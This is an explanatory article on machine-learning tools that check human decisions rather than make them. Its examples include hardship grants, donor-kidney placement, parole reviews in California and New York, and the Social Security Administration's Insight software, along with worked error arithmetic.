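# Machine-learning systems that check decisions without making them

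## What it means for a machine to check a decision instead of making it

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, usually records of past cases, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such programs to read scans, tax offices to rank returns for inspection, and schools to score essays. Most of the argument about them concerns programs that make a decision, or that predict something about a person so that an official can decide. But an organisation can also run a program over decisions its staff have already made or drafted, to find the ones that may be wrong.

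A system has an *audit role* when it examines decisions or drafts and reports what it finds, while a person or body keeps the power to decide. A *flag* is the system's report that a decision, draft or case may need a closer look. The *reviewer* is whoever receives the flag and decides what to do about it. The alternative to an audit role is *partial automation*, in which the system's output settles some cases, or some steps of every case, without a fresh human judgement. The difference has consequences under European law, and simple arithmetic shows that the same program can reduce errors in one design and add to them in the other.

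### One application, step by step

Take an invented but ordinary case, a university fund that gives grants to students who have run out of money.

1. The student fills in a form and attaches bank statements and a tenancy agreement.
2. A caseworker reads the file and works out the student's monthly income and rent.
3. The caseworker applies the fund's rules and drafts a decision with reasons.
4. The caseworker signs the decision and sends it.
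5. A student who disagrees can appeal to the head of the office.
6. The decision goes into an archive with several thousand others.

A program can check a decision at almost any point. At step 2, while the decision is being made, it can compare the income the caseworker typed in with the bank statements and report a mismatch. Between steps 3 and 4, it can compare the whole draft with the rules, when a correction is still easy because the student hasn't heard anything yet. After step 4, it can mark a single decision for a second look, such as the refusal of a file that closely resembles those the fund usually accepts. At step 6, it can compare decisions across the whole archive and show that one caseworker refuses students twice as often as another, though this doesn't identify any particular refusal as wrong.

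The order in which the person and the machine give their opinions matters, because people tend to anchor, or lean too heavily on the first opinion. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, built a mathematical model of medical diagnosis that includes this habit. One of their examples is IDx-DR, a device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Used as a gatekeeper, the device screens the patient first, and a negative result settles the case without a referral to a specialist, which is partial automation. If the specialist examines the patient first and consults the device afterwards, the device is a check. In the model, the check leads to fewer missed diagnoses than either the gatekeeper or the specialist alone, though it can also add false diagnoses. The result is theoretical, and Dai and Singh illustrate it with data on glaucoma patients.

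Someone has to receive the system's flags. The caseworker knows the file best but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The head of the office can order a correction. An outside body, such as an ombudsman, is more independent but often has less power. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses the review of parole decisions in California as its example. It proposes sending flags to an internal review unit, an independent auditor, or lawyers preparing appeals, rather than to the frontline decision-makers.

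A program could instead do part of the same fund's work. It could pay every small claim whose documents match the form and leave the rest to caseworkers, or it could calculate the income figure in every case, with no way for the caseworker to change it. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) uses the word "delegate" for an AI system that acts for a person who doesn't review its choice, and the program would be a delegate for part of the hardship fund's work. Delegation is attractive because it can handle many cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, points out that helping people with individual decisions doesn't scale, because a person still has to make each one. The audit role has the same limit, since it leaves all the work of step 3 to people and adds the work of reading flags.

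### Donor kidneys: rules that decide and cases that go to people

In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that handle donor organs offer each kidney in the order set by a national priority list, and the kidney deteriorates while they do so. If they expect this to take too long, they may place the kidney out of sequence, which passes over patients with higher priority. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) propose letting learned rules make most of these choices and refer the rest to human experts.

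The system contains two models, each made of readable if-then rules about the donor and the organ. Each model estimates the probability that somebody on the list will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers, with a 99% confidence interval. The kidney should stay on the list if that probability is above two-thirds and leave if it is below. A model's estimate counts only if its whole interval lies on one side of that threshold. If both estimates count and agree, or only one counts, that result determines the decision. If neither counts, or the two disagree, the case goes to a person. On 21,574 past kidneys, the system settled 93.5% of cases and referred 6.5% to a person.

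The test used historical records, with a more complex model standing in for the human experts. The system decides only whether a kidney leaves the sequence, not who gets it. Its referrals also miss many of the hard cases. When only one model voted (14% of kidneys), the rules predicted correctly only 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the model, but the system does not refer those cases. The stand-in model was correct on 70% of the kidneys that the system did refer.

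Past decisions record what people did, which may not be what they should have done, so Pollack and colleagues also had a language-model agent compare 113 of the rules with the medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians, and considering the opposite action for eight. The researchers describe this audit as exploratory. Clinicians could review 113 rules before anything runs automatically, but they could not realistically reread 21,574 kidney files.

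### What a check is for, and what it counts as a mistake

In the hardship fund example, suppose a caseworker refuses a student whose income is below the limit, because the student has some savings. Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on the *standard of error*, meaning what the system counts as a mistake. The same refusal can fail one of the following four standards and pass the other three. If the fund's rules exclude savings from the calculation, the refusal breaks a rule. If the rules leave savings to the caseworker's discretion, the refusal may still depart from what colleagues do in similar cases. If the student drops out in March because they can't pay rent, the refusal had a bad outcome. An experienced caseworker who read the file might also disagree with the refusal.

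The standard a decision is checked against should depend on the purpose of the check. A check meant to correct individual errors works best when it looks for broken rules or wrong facts, because the reviewer can confirm them from the file. Later outcomes are harder to use for this purpose. The fund can find out that a student it refused dropped out, but it can't observe whether a grant would have kept her enrolled.

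Checking whether like cases are treated alike requires comparing them. Bell and colleagues describe a method that gathers the cases most similar to each other on a chosen set of factors and looks for the few that ended differently. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues on moral grounds that people are entitled to similar decisions unless there is a reason to treat them differently, and that nobody can plan a life around an institution that decides haphazardly. A consistency check can mislead when an office is consistently wrong. If every caseworker but one wrongly counts savings, the check will flag the decisions of the one who follows the rules.

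A check can also reveal patterns by applying a standard to a whole set of decisions. Bell and colleagues cite research by David Baldus and others, who collected data by hand from thousands of records of death-penalty cases. Baldus and his collaborators found that a death sentence was more likely if the victim was White than if the victim was Black. Lawyers and legislators then used the finding for decades as evidence about the process. Such evidence has to withstand challenges, so outsiders must be able to inspect and dispute the standard. It also requires data on the decisions that weren't flagged, because a rate can't be calculated from the flagged decisions alone.

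Checking decisions can also serve to teach the people who make them. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* recounts how Amazon analysed its own hiring and found that applicants who used words such as "executed", which men use more often in their applications, were more likely to be hired. The company could then warn its hiring managers. A flag without a reason might get one file corrected, but the manager would learn very little from it. An expert's explained disagreement is probably the most useful standard for teaching.

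Finally, a check can help reviewers decide where to spend limited time. If the head of the hardship fund can reread 50 files a month, the system only has to rank files by the chance that a second reading would change the result. Coglianese thinks such systems raise few worries about accountability when government auditors and inspectors use them, because they "only point humans to possible regulatory or tax violations" and any penalty rests on what the human then finds. That seems right about the penalty but is less convincing about the inspection, which can burden even people who did nothing wrong.

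### Counting the errors

Suppose the fund makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Each decision is either a grant or a refusal, so reversing it turns a wrong decision into a right one and vice versa. A program flags 60 of the 100 wrong decisions and 90 of the 900 right ones.

The program's *recall*, the share of all wrong decisions that it flags, is 60%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct decisions that it flags, is 10%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that fall on wrong decisions, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Most of its flags are mistaken, even though it flags only 10% of correct decisions, because there are many more correct decisions than wrong ones.

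*Uptake* is the share of flags on which the reviewer acts. Suppose reviewers reverse 70% of the flagged decisions that were wrong, which removes 42 errors, and 5% of the flagged decisions that were right, which adds 4.5 errors on average. Errors fall from 100 to 62.5. If every flag instead reversed the decision automatically, the 40 errors that the program missed would remain and the reversals would add 90 more. The total would be 130, which is 30 more than without the program.

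Now give the same reviewers a better program, one that flags 90 of the wrong decisions and only nine of the right ones.

| | Weaker program | Better program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged, of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Right decisions flagged, of 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Precision | 40% | 91% |
| Errors left if people review the flags | 62.5 | about 37 |
| Errors left if every flag reverses the decision | 130 | 19 |

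The ranking flips with the better program. The reviewers keep about eight or nine correct decisions from being reversed, but they also leave 27 real errors uncorrected after the program has flagged them.

The general condition takes a few lines. Let E be the number of wrong decisions and C the number of correct ones, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate, u the uptake of flags that are right, and w the uptake of flags that are wrong. Then:

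- errors after human review = E − E·r·u + C·f·w
- errors after automatic reversal = E − E·r + C·f

Automatic reversal gives fewer errors when

E·r·(1 − u) > C·f·(1 − w).

With the weaker program, reviewers saw 18 real errors flagged but left them alone, and they correctly ignored 85.5 false flags. With the better program, the corresponding numbers were 27 and 8.55.

Dividing both sides by the total number of flags turns this into a condition on precision. Automatic reversal beats human review when precision exceeds (1 − w) / ((1 − w) + (1 − u)), which for these reviewers is 76%. Human review beats doing nothing only when precision exceeds w / (u + w), here about 7%. If only the number of errors matters, the fund should switch the program off below 7%, have people review the flags between 7% and 76%, and reverse flagged decisions automatically above 76%.

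Two recent mathematical papers reach similar conclusions, though they model a person who combines a program's assessment with her own, not a reviewer who receives flags. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) recommends withholding the program's output while the program is weak, showing it in a middle band, and automating once the program is strong enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that automation usually has to wait until the program is better than the unaided person. The exception is when the person and the program rely on largely the same information, in which case the middle band disappears. The hardship fund example shows why. Reviewers who can't tell good flags from bad ones act on both equally often, so u equals w, both limits move to 50%, and human review is never the best of the three options, whatever the precision.

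The outcome therefore depends on u and w, but published uptake figures often combine the two. *iSight* (2026), a study of a program that helps pathologists interpret stained tissue, reports that the pathologists switched to the program's answer in 34.3%, 28.0% and 21.3% of disagreements, depending on the task. The reviewers in the example have a similar overall uptake, 31%, with the weaker program. Reviewers who accepted 31% of flags at random would have the same uptake, and they would leave the fund with more errors than it started with.

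Experiments support the idea that the answer changes with the program's quality. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better when people alone outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

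*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true. When the program was confident, people who saw its estimate did worse than if they had just followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to people, and showing those people the program's estimate added almost nothing. The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced the 2024 model used in the experiment. The best mix of people and program would then barely beat the program alone, which counts against the hope that human review will always add accuracy. But the participants needed no training for the task, and the policies studied don't include one in which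 a person judges first and a program checks afterwards.

### What the count leaves out

Reviewing flagged decisions takes time, and an office that makes fewer errors gets less benefit from it. With the weaker program, the fund's reviewers reread 150 files to remove 37.5 errors, or four files for each error. If only 20 of the 1,000 decisions had been wrong, a program with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have flagged 110 files, and reviewers would have removed 3.5 errors, rereading more than 30 files for each.

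The formula also treats all errors as equal. A wrongful refusal may prevent a student from finishing her degree, while a wrongful grant costs the fund a few hundred pounds. Pollack and colleagues weight errors differently in their kidney rules. They count needlessly taking a kidney out of sequence as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place one on the list, which gives the two-thirds threshold. The hardship fund could go further and use both designs, automatically reversing flagged refusals and sending flagged grants to a person for review.

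*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that software makes it hard to identify who is responsible for a decision, and that it shuts out any fact for which the form has no field. Its example is a system that assessed people for a state-provided caregiver. For a question about foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A reviewer who opens the file can catch that, but one who approves every flag in a few seconds will not, and the decision is then effectively automated.

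The hardest omission to repair is that u, w and even E can change once people start using the program. *Alert fatigue* is the habit of ignoring flags that forms when too many are unhelpful, and it lowers u. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, means following the system's output when one's own judgement would have been better, and it raises w. People may also work differently before any flag appears. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put in less effort when the program showed a confident prediction, although the effect on accuracy was small. Other people may put in more effort. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case. One of them "felt like someone else was watching over me judging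 my decision". Seven comments are weak evidence, but if the effect is real, a check could prevent some errors without having to flag them.

The number of errors found and corrected is a *process measure*: it shows how well the work was done, rather than the *final outcome* for the people affected. The fund could cut its errors from 100 to 62.5 and just as many students might still drop out, if the corrected refusals mostly concerned students who would have stayed enrolled anyway.

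## Parole hearings in California and New York: looking for inconsistent decisions after the fact

A parole board decides whether a person who has served the minimum part of a prison sentence can leave prison. In California, most candidates are serving life sentences. The state's Board of Parole Hearings scheduled 6,061 hearings in 2019 and granted parole in 1,184 cases. By law, the board must "normally" grant parole unless the candidate poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. The board judges that risk by weighing fifteen loosely worded factors, such as whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". A commissioner and a deputy question the candidate, then announce a decision with reasons. If they deny parole, the candidate waits three to fifteen years for another hearing.

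According to Bell and colleagues, the governor's office reviews every grant of parole but only a small fraction of denials. A court will overturn a denial only if the record lacks even a "modicum" of evidence that the candidate is dangerous, and the state doesn't have to provide a lawyer for the challenge. Officials are therefore much more likely to catch a wrongful grant than a wrongful denial.

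The Recon Approach proposes using machine learning to find decisions that deserve another look. The first part, *reconnaissance*, looks for patterns across thousands of decisions, such as a factor that commissioners weigh heavily without saying so. The second part, *reconsideration*, flags individual decisions that don't fit those patterns.

### From 35,105 transcripts to a list of cases

A California parole hearing produces a transcript that averages about 150 pages, but no table of facts. Researchers who wanted to compare decisions had to read the transcripts themselves, and earlier studies covered between 103 and 754 hearings. Bell and colleagues obtained 35,105 transcripts, covering 2007 to 2019, and began building software to read them.

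The software has to answer about fifty questions about each hearing, such as which rehabilitation programmes the candidate completed and when the prison last wrote the candidate up for breaking its rules. The commissioner's name is easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether the candidate was on drugs during the crime, because the transcript may also mention drugs in connection with the candidate's family or life in prison.

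Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, a Stanford dissertation from the same project, explains how facts were extracted from the transcripts. Most language models could then read only 500 to 1,000 words at a time, and the average hearing runs to 20,000. In one method, parole experts wrote rules to pick out the passage most likely to contain a given fact, and a language model read only that passage. Current models can read a whole transcript, which makes this step less necessary. The project produced a table of 33 facts about each of 34,994 hearings and a smaller table, compiled mostly by hand, of 55 facts about each of 688 hearings.

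Extraction errors harm a list of individual cases more than a study of patterns. If the software misses a recent write-up, a well-founded denial will look out of line with similar cases. Hong ranked automated extraction as the least reliable source, used human annotations or official records where they existed, and dropped some facts because the data were unreliable. But in the large table, nearly all the values for the last write-up, the psychologist's risk rating and the candidate's job offers came from automated extraction. As a check, Hong repeated the main analysis on only the 688 hand-labelled hearings. A reviewer would still need to check the facts of each flagged case against its transcript.

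To model how commissioners decide, Bell and colleagues built two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, from the same sample of hearings. The first question in one tree is whether a psychologist rated the candidate low risk, and in the other it is whether the candidate had a write-up in the last five years. The two trees predict the board's decisions about equally well, so their accuracy isn't enough to tell which of them, if either, describes how the commissioners actually decide.

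The researchers propose using a *nearest-neighbour* search to find the few cases that ended differently from similar ones. The search treats each case as a point, positioned by the chosen factors, and compares it with the closest points. In a hypothetical example, the board grants parole to 90% of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and had no write-ups in five years. The tool would flag the other 10%. The prototype used 426 hand-coded hearings and let a user enter an imaginary candidate and see the most similar real cases.

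The designer has to decide which hearings count as similar. Fifty yes-or-no factors allow about 10^15 combinations, so almost no candidate would have an exact match among 35,105 hearings. The designer must therefore leave factors out or accept looser matches, and either choice makes it easier to miss a relevant difference. The search also needs groups in which the board nearly always decides the same way. In one branch of the first decision tree, the board denied 60 candidates and granted parole to 27, so neither outcome is unusual enough there to count as an anomaly.

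Transcripts also contain things that commissioners would be unlikely to report about themselves. An early tool that searched for odd language found a hearing in which a commissioner called the candidate a "smart ass". Such a remark could justify a second look at the hearing even if its outcome matched those of all similar cases.

The finished list would go to reviewers, including the governor's, not to the commissioners who made the decisions. A denial becomes final only 120 days after the hearing, which leaves time for a review. The candidate has already heard the result by then, whereas a judge in a benefits case receives the flag on a draft, before the claimant hears the decision.

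In 2021, Bell and colleagues wrote that the technology for reconsideration was "not yet fully developed". Two years later, Hong described the project's partnerships as groundwork for developing it. At that point, the part of the system meant to flag individual cases was still a design, with no measurements of its recall, precision or uptake.

### What the patterns showed

Hong used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to the outcome while holding the other recorded factors constant. Which commissioner heard the case made a significant difference to a candidate's chances, and commissioners varied widely in how punitive they were. Whether the district attorney appeared at the hearing also mattered. Hong found racial disparities in the quality of candidates' legal representation and in how much of a voice they had at the hearing, two factors that helped predict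 the outcome.

These associations may not be causal. A candidate who can pay for a private lawyer may also have a job lined up and a family with a spare room, which might impress commissioners regardless of what the lawyer says. The differences between commissioners are harder to dismiss, unless some of them regularly get more difficult cases. Hong compared the grant rates of 52 commissioners with what chance would produce, and repeated the main regression with an adjustment for the prison where each hearing took place.

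Earlier studies differ on the effect of race itself. Bell's study of 426 hearings for people who committed their crimes when young found that the board was more likely to deny parole to Black candidates. A study of 754 California transcripts found no statistically significant effect of race.

A gap between commissioners can justify better training or a change in how the board assigns hearings. But it doesn't show which decisions were wrong, just as the gap between two caseworkers at the hardship fund didn't.

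### New York: checking parole decisions against later arrests

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) used a different standard of error for New York's parole board. They asked how well its decisions separated people who would be arrested again from people who wouldn't.

A model trained on 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015 uses 91 facts about each man, including his age, sentence and earlier arrests, to estimate his chance of any arrest within three years and of an arrest for a violent felony. Given a man who was arrested after release and one who wasn't, the model assigns the arrested man the higher risk 79% of the time. For violent felony arrests, the figure is about 72%.

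The board's decisions had little to do with these estimates. The men it denied had much the same range of predicted risk as the men it released. About 31% of the released men were arrested within three years. The model predicts that the figure would have been 35% if the board had released everyone.

Laqueur and Copus then ranked all candidates by predicted risk and calculated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk men first. Because the model might underestimate the risk from men the board had denied parole, they repeated the calculation assuming those men's true risk was twice the prediction.

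| 2015 | Actual | If predictions are right | If denied men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest release rate with no rise in arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest within three years, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest within three years, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Even on the cautious assumption, the release rate could have more than doubled. Releasing more men at the same arrest rate would still produce more arrests, because the rate is the share of *released* men who are later arrested. Out of 1,000 candidates, the actual board would release 200, and 66 of them would later be arrested. Releasing 490 could lead to as many as 162 arrests, although some of those would otherwise have happened later, after the men finished their sentences. The bottom two rows of the table make a cleaner comparison because they hold the number of releases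 fixed. On the cautious assumption, arrests fall from 66 to 34.

The researchers also found that the board could have released Black, Hispanic and White men at equal rates and kept almost all of these gains.

### The men whose outcomes nobody saw

All of this depends on predictions for men who stayed in prison. A commissioner might deny parole because a candidate made a threat at the hearing, but the model uses only administrative records, which would not include the threat. Since the model was trained on released men, it could then underestimate the risk of those the board denied. This is the *selective-labels problem*, in which the outcome is known only for people who received one of the two possible decisions.

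Laqueur and Copus tested in three ways whether the commissioners knew something damning that the records omitted. First, they looked at 3,642 men whom the board denied and then heard again by the end of 2015. A separate model, which predicted the board's decisions, had given these men an average 20% chance of release at the first hearing. If the commissioners had known something damning, far fewer should have succeeded at the second hearing, but 24% did. This evidence is only indirect, because a prisoner can change in two years and the test concerns what influenced the board, not what the men would have done after release.

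A more direct test used 6,784 men who were denied parole and left prison when their sentences ended, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well, but it predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7% were, a rate 30% higher than predicted. The underestimate was larger among men with higher predicted risk, which is reassuring because the hypothetical board would release low-risk men first. The test can't cover men serving sentences such as 15 years to life, because those sentences have no end date.

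The last test used an increase in the board's release rate. In 2017, after several new commissioners had joined, the board released 31% of candidates, though the candidates looked much the same as before. The model predicted that 15% of the released men would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. The earlier board would have denied about 35% of these men. If they accounted for the whole gap, their risk was roughly 50% higher than predicted. The violent arrest rate matched the prediction of 3%.

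None of the tests suggests that the risk was twice the prediction, so the table's cautious column seems reasonable for the board as a whole. It provides weaker support for releasing any particular man serving a life sentence.

### The same file, two different flags

Two hypothetical prisoners, both denied parole, illustrate how a consistency check differs from a check based on risk. The first is 62 and has served 30 years for murder. The model predicts a 1% chance that he will be arrested for a violent crime, but the board denies nearly everyone convicted of a similar murder. The risk check flags his denial and the consistency check doesn't. The second is a 27-year-old burglar with a 60% predicted chance of arrest. The board usually releases men with his record, so the consistency check flags his denial. Judged by risk, the board was right to deny him and should also have denied the similar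 men it released.

The first man resembles real cases in New York. Among the men the board released, about 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus suspect that the board was punishing notorious crimes or protecting itself from political blame, though it may also have been bad at judging risk.

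New York law lets the board consider whether a release would make the crime seem less serious and weaken respect for the law, so a denial that punishes the crime isn't necessarily a mistake. Laqueur and Copus accept that they are therefore evaluating the law as well as the board, and they don't advocate using their model to guide parole decisions. They use it to evaluate an institution, whereas the Recon Approach is also meant to produce a list of cases.

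Checking for consistency avoids the selective-labels problem, because the board's decision is on record for everyone, including the people it denied. But the software may not have all the facts the board used. In California, the board can use confidential material from a prisoner's file that it shows to nobody else at the hearing, so a denial that looks arbitrary may have a good reason that neither the software nor the prisoner has access to.

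### When most of the decisions are biased

If a parole board usually discriminates, a model of its past decisions may treat discrimination as normal. Bell and colleagues consider this the most fundamental challenge to their approach.

In an invented example of when the objection holds, 100 candidates have the same record, and 50 of them are Black. The tool flags a denial if the board granted parole to at least 90% of the comparison group.

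| | Mild bias | Severe bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to Black candidates, of 50 | 42 | 10 |
| Grants to other candidates, of 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Denials flagged, comparing everyone together | 10 (8 Black) | 0 |
| Denials flagged, comparing within each group | 2 (0 Black) | 5 (0 Black) |
| Denials flagged, comparing everyone with non-Black candidates | 10 (8 Black) | 45 (40 Black) |

When bias is mild, a tool that ignores race works well, and most of the people it flags are those the bias harmed. When bias is severe, the tool flags nobody, because the board no longer treats all candidates consistently. Comparing candidates only within their own racial group is even worse, because it helps only people who are not Black. A tool that officially ignores race could produce a similar result if its factors include a close substitute for race.

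Feedback can then make the problem permanent. Bell and colleagues want the tool to learn from whether reviewers reverse the decisions it flags. If it rarely flags denials of Black candidates, reviewers will rarely reverse them, and the tool will learn to flag even fewer.

They reply that nobody should use reconsideration without reconnaissance. Studying the patterns would reveal the racial gap, and the designers could then build a tool that estimates how the board would have treated the same candidate if he or she were not Black. The bottom row of the table is based on this idea, which works in both columns. They also recommend consulting prisoners, lawyers, commissioners and legislators about which factors to include, and publishing the factors the designers rejected, with reasons.

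Another safeguard is to send reviewers some randomly chosen cases along with the flagged ones and compare how often they reverse each kind. If they reverse the random cases more often, the tool needs fixing. The random sample would also give a rough estimate of how many questionable decisions the tool misses.

The reply works for racial bias, where there is a better-treated group to compare with, but not if the board is too harsh on everybody, or on everyone convicted of murder. A perfectly consistent board could keep thousands of harmless people in prison without having any of its decisions flagged. Finding that kind of error requires a standard from outside the board's decisions, such as the later arrests that Laqueur and Copus used.

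### Getting the data, and getting someone to act

Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which California's corrections department refused to release. Negotiations and a lawsuit delayed the project by about nine months before a court ruled that the data were public records. An official also asked the team to drop a researcher who had published evidence of racial disparity in parole and suggested the board's own General Counsel as a replacement, but the team declined. Other places are more restrictive. Georgia law classifies the information its parole board keeps as confidential state secrets, and France bans profiling individual judges.

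Missing data can limit the analysis even when an agency cooperates. One common method for handling the selective-labels problem is to train a model on people released by strict decision-makers and test it on the larger group released by lenient ones. Laqueur and Copus couldn't use this method in New York because the state's records didn't identify the commissioners in each case.

Even if a reliable list of flagged cases reached California's reviewers, a difference from similar cases would not be a ground for reversing a decision. The board's review unit can recommend a change, but the full board can then reverse the decision only for an error of law, an error of fact or new information. A flag could lead a reviewer to a factual mistake in the transcript, but if the commissioner took a harsher view than most colleagues would have, there may be nothing to correct. The unit can also bring forward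 the date of the next hearing, which may be the more realistic remedy. Appeal lawyers have a stronger motive to pursue the flagged cases, but they face the courts' "modicum" test, which even a very unusual denial can pass.

The governor can reverse the board's decisions in murder cases, and governors have differed greatly in how often they do so. Hong reports that Governor Davis reversed 97% of the board's grants, while Governor Brown reversed 14% in 2015. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that one board might use their tools to reverse thousands of denials and another only a handful, and that both could claim to be treating like cases alike.

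## Disability benefit decisions in the United States: flagging errors in drafts and appeals

The Social Security Administration, a US federal agency, pays disability benefits to people who can't work. It processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). A state office makes the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask that office to reconsider, then ask for a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges, then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and finally sue in federal court. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health insurance.

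Insight is a program that checks the judges' written decisions for about 30 kinds of quality issue. Kurt Glaze, an attorney at the Social Security Administration, proposed it in 2015 and later described it with Ho and other colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (2022). The main independent account is *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

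Insight checks whether decisions comply with written rules, and flags those that may break one of the agency's policies or contradict themselves. Unlike a parole commissioner in California, a disability judge has to make particular findings in a particular order, so a program can find a fault in a single decision without comparing it with others.

### The five-step test

The judge works through five questions:

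1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does the claimant have a severe, medically established impairment that will last at least 12 months or end in death? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is the impairment as serious as one of the roughly 200 on the agency's list? If so, the claimant is disabled.
4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the claim fails.
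5. Can the claimant do any other work, given his or her age, education and experience? If not, the claimant is disabled.

The last two questions depend on the claimant's *residual functional capacity*, the most they can still do despite the impairment. If a decision says on one page that the claimant can't lift more than ten pounds and on another that she can go back to loading trucks, it contains an error, whatever the medical evidence shows.

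Staff write decisions in a template that prompts for each step's finding in order. A program can therefore look for each finding in a predictable place, which wasn't possible with the parole transcripts.

The agency had also spent years making its rules more precise. Members of the Appeals Council mapped the test into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision, and their staff made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges and staff had developed shortcuts that skipped parts of the test and usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. A flag suits that kind of error because someone who skipped a step out of habit has little reason to defend the omission.

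### How Insight checks a decision

Glaze and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies only to people of a certain age. Suppose a draft awards benefits under a rule for claimants aged 55 or over. The check would go like this:

1. Insight extracts the draft's findings from the text, including the rule it cites.
2. It retrieves the claimant's date of birth from the agency's case-processing system.
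3. It calculates the claimant's age at the start and end of the period in question.
4. It compares those ages with the rule. If the claimant was 53 throughout, it flags the citation and links to the relevant policy.

The date of birth has to come from outside the draft, because a draft that gave the wrong age and then applied the rule for that age would be internally consistent.

A programmer can write the age comparison as an if-then rule. For issues that are harder to reduce to a rule, Insight uses classifiers, programs that learn to sort text into categories from labelled examples. Agency lawyers labelled past decisions to provide these examples. In 2022 many of the flags still relied on fairly simple machine learning, so current language models could do much more with the same text than the tool Glaze and colleagues describe.

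Insight doesn't recommend a remedy, and the age example shows why that is sensible. The writer may have cited the wrong rule when the right one also leads to an award. The judge may have misread the claimant's age, in which case the right rule might lead to a denial. Or the birth date in the case system may be wrong and the draft correct. Insight can detect the conflict, but someone has to open the file to find out whether to correct the draft or the case system. Insight's interface includes a reminder that a flag is only a starting point for staff's own analysis.

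Insight also has less information than the judge. Glaze and colleagues say that tools like it would need the same information as the staff to match their accuracy. If a draft misreports what a doctor found but is otherwise consistent, a check of the draft against case records could easily miss the mistake.

### On a draft and on appeal

At the hearing level, the judge writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews it. Staff can run Insight on the draft and fix problems before the claimant receives the decision. The agency finished introducing the tool to all decision writers in September 2018 and required them to use it for decisions that granted everything the claimant had asked for.

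At the appeal level, an analyst runs Insight on a decision that a judge has already issued. The analyst then recommends that an appeals judge or officer leave the decision alone, change it, reverse it, or *remand* it (send it back to a hearing judge). Using Insight was voluntary at this level. The analyst didn't write the decision and has no reason to protect it, but a correction at this stage comes late. Between 2008 and 2019, most claimants waited over a year for the agency to resolve an appeal.

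The Inspector General surveyed staff at both levels. These are the answers of the 274 who had used Insight:

| | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing staff (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flags accurate | 80% | 80% |
| Found the flags useful | 76% | 69% |
| Said Insight made them faster | 37% | 10% |
| Said Insight made them slower | 7% | 23% |

Fewer than half of the people surveyed replied, and the hearing group is small. Still, the two groups rated the flags as equally accurate but differed a lot on their effect on time. One user attributed this to most of the feedback arriving after the draft is complete, so that acting on it means rewriting. The flags add work for decision writers, but they shorten the search for errors that analysts have to do anyway.

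The agency required the check only for full awards, where an error would usually go unnoticed. A claimant who wins everything has no reason to appeal, and in fiscal 2014 and 2015 the agency reviewed only 1.6% of favourable decisions before paying. Claimants can appeal a denial, but this protects only those who do, and a wrongful denial harms a claimant more than a wrongful award does. The agency said it planned to extend the requirement to denials.

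### Fewer cases returned, among people who chose the tool

The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use Insight. Analysts used it 55% to 60% of the time. With Insight, they recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 without it, and finished cases 4.7 days sooner. Appeals judges and officers sent 12.6% of the Insight cases back to the analyst for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the others.

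The return rate is the most interesting of these figures. If analysts had recorded more errors only because they accepted bad flags, the appeals judges would probably have sent back more of their work.

Analysts decided for themselves when to use Insight, so the gap in return rates could have arisen even if Insight had no effect. Suppose careful analysts have 10% of their cases returned and the rest have 25% returned. If careful analysts handled five-sixths of the Insight cases and a quarter of the others, the return rates would be 12.5% and 21.3%, almost exactly what the study found. Careful analysts would have to be heavily concentrated among the Insight cases to produce the whole gap, so Insight may well explain part of it, but the study can't show how much.

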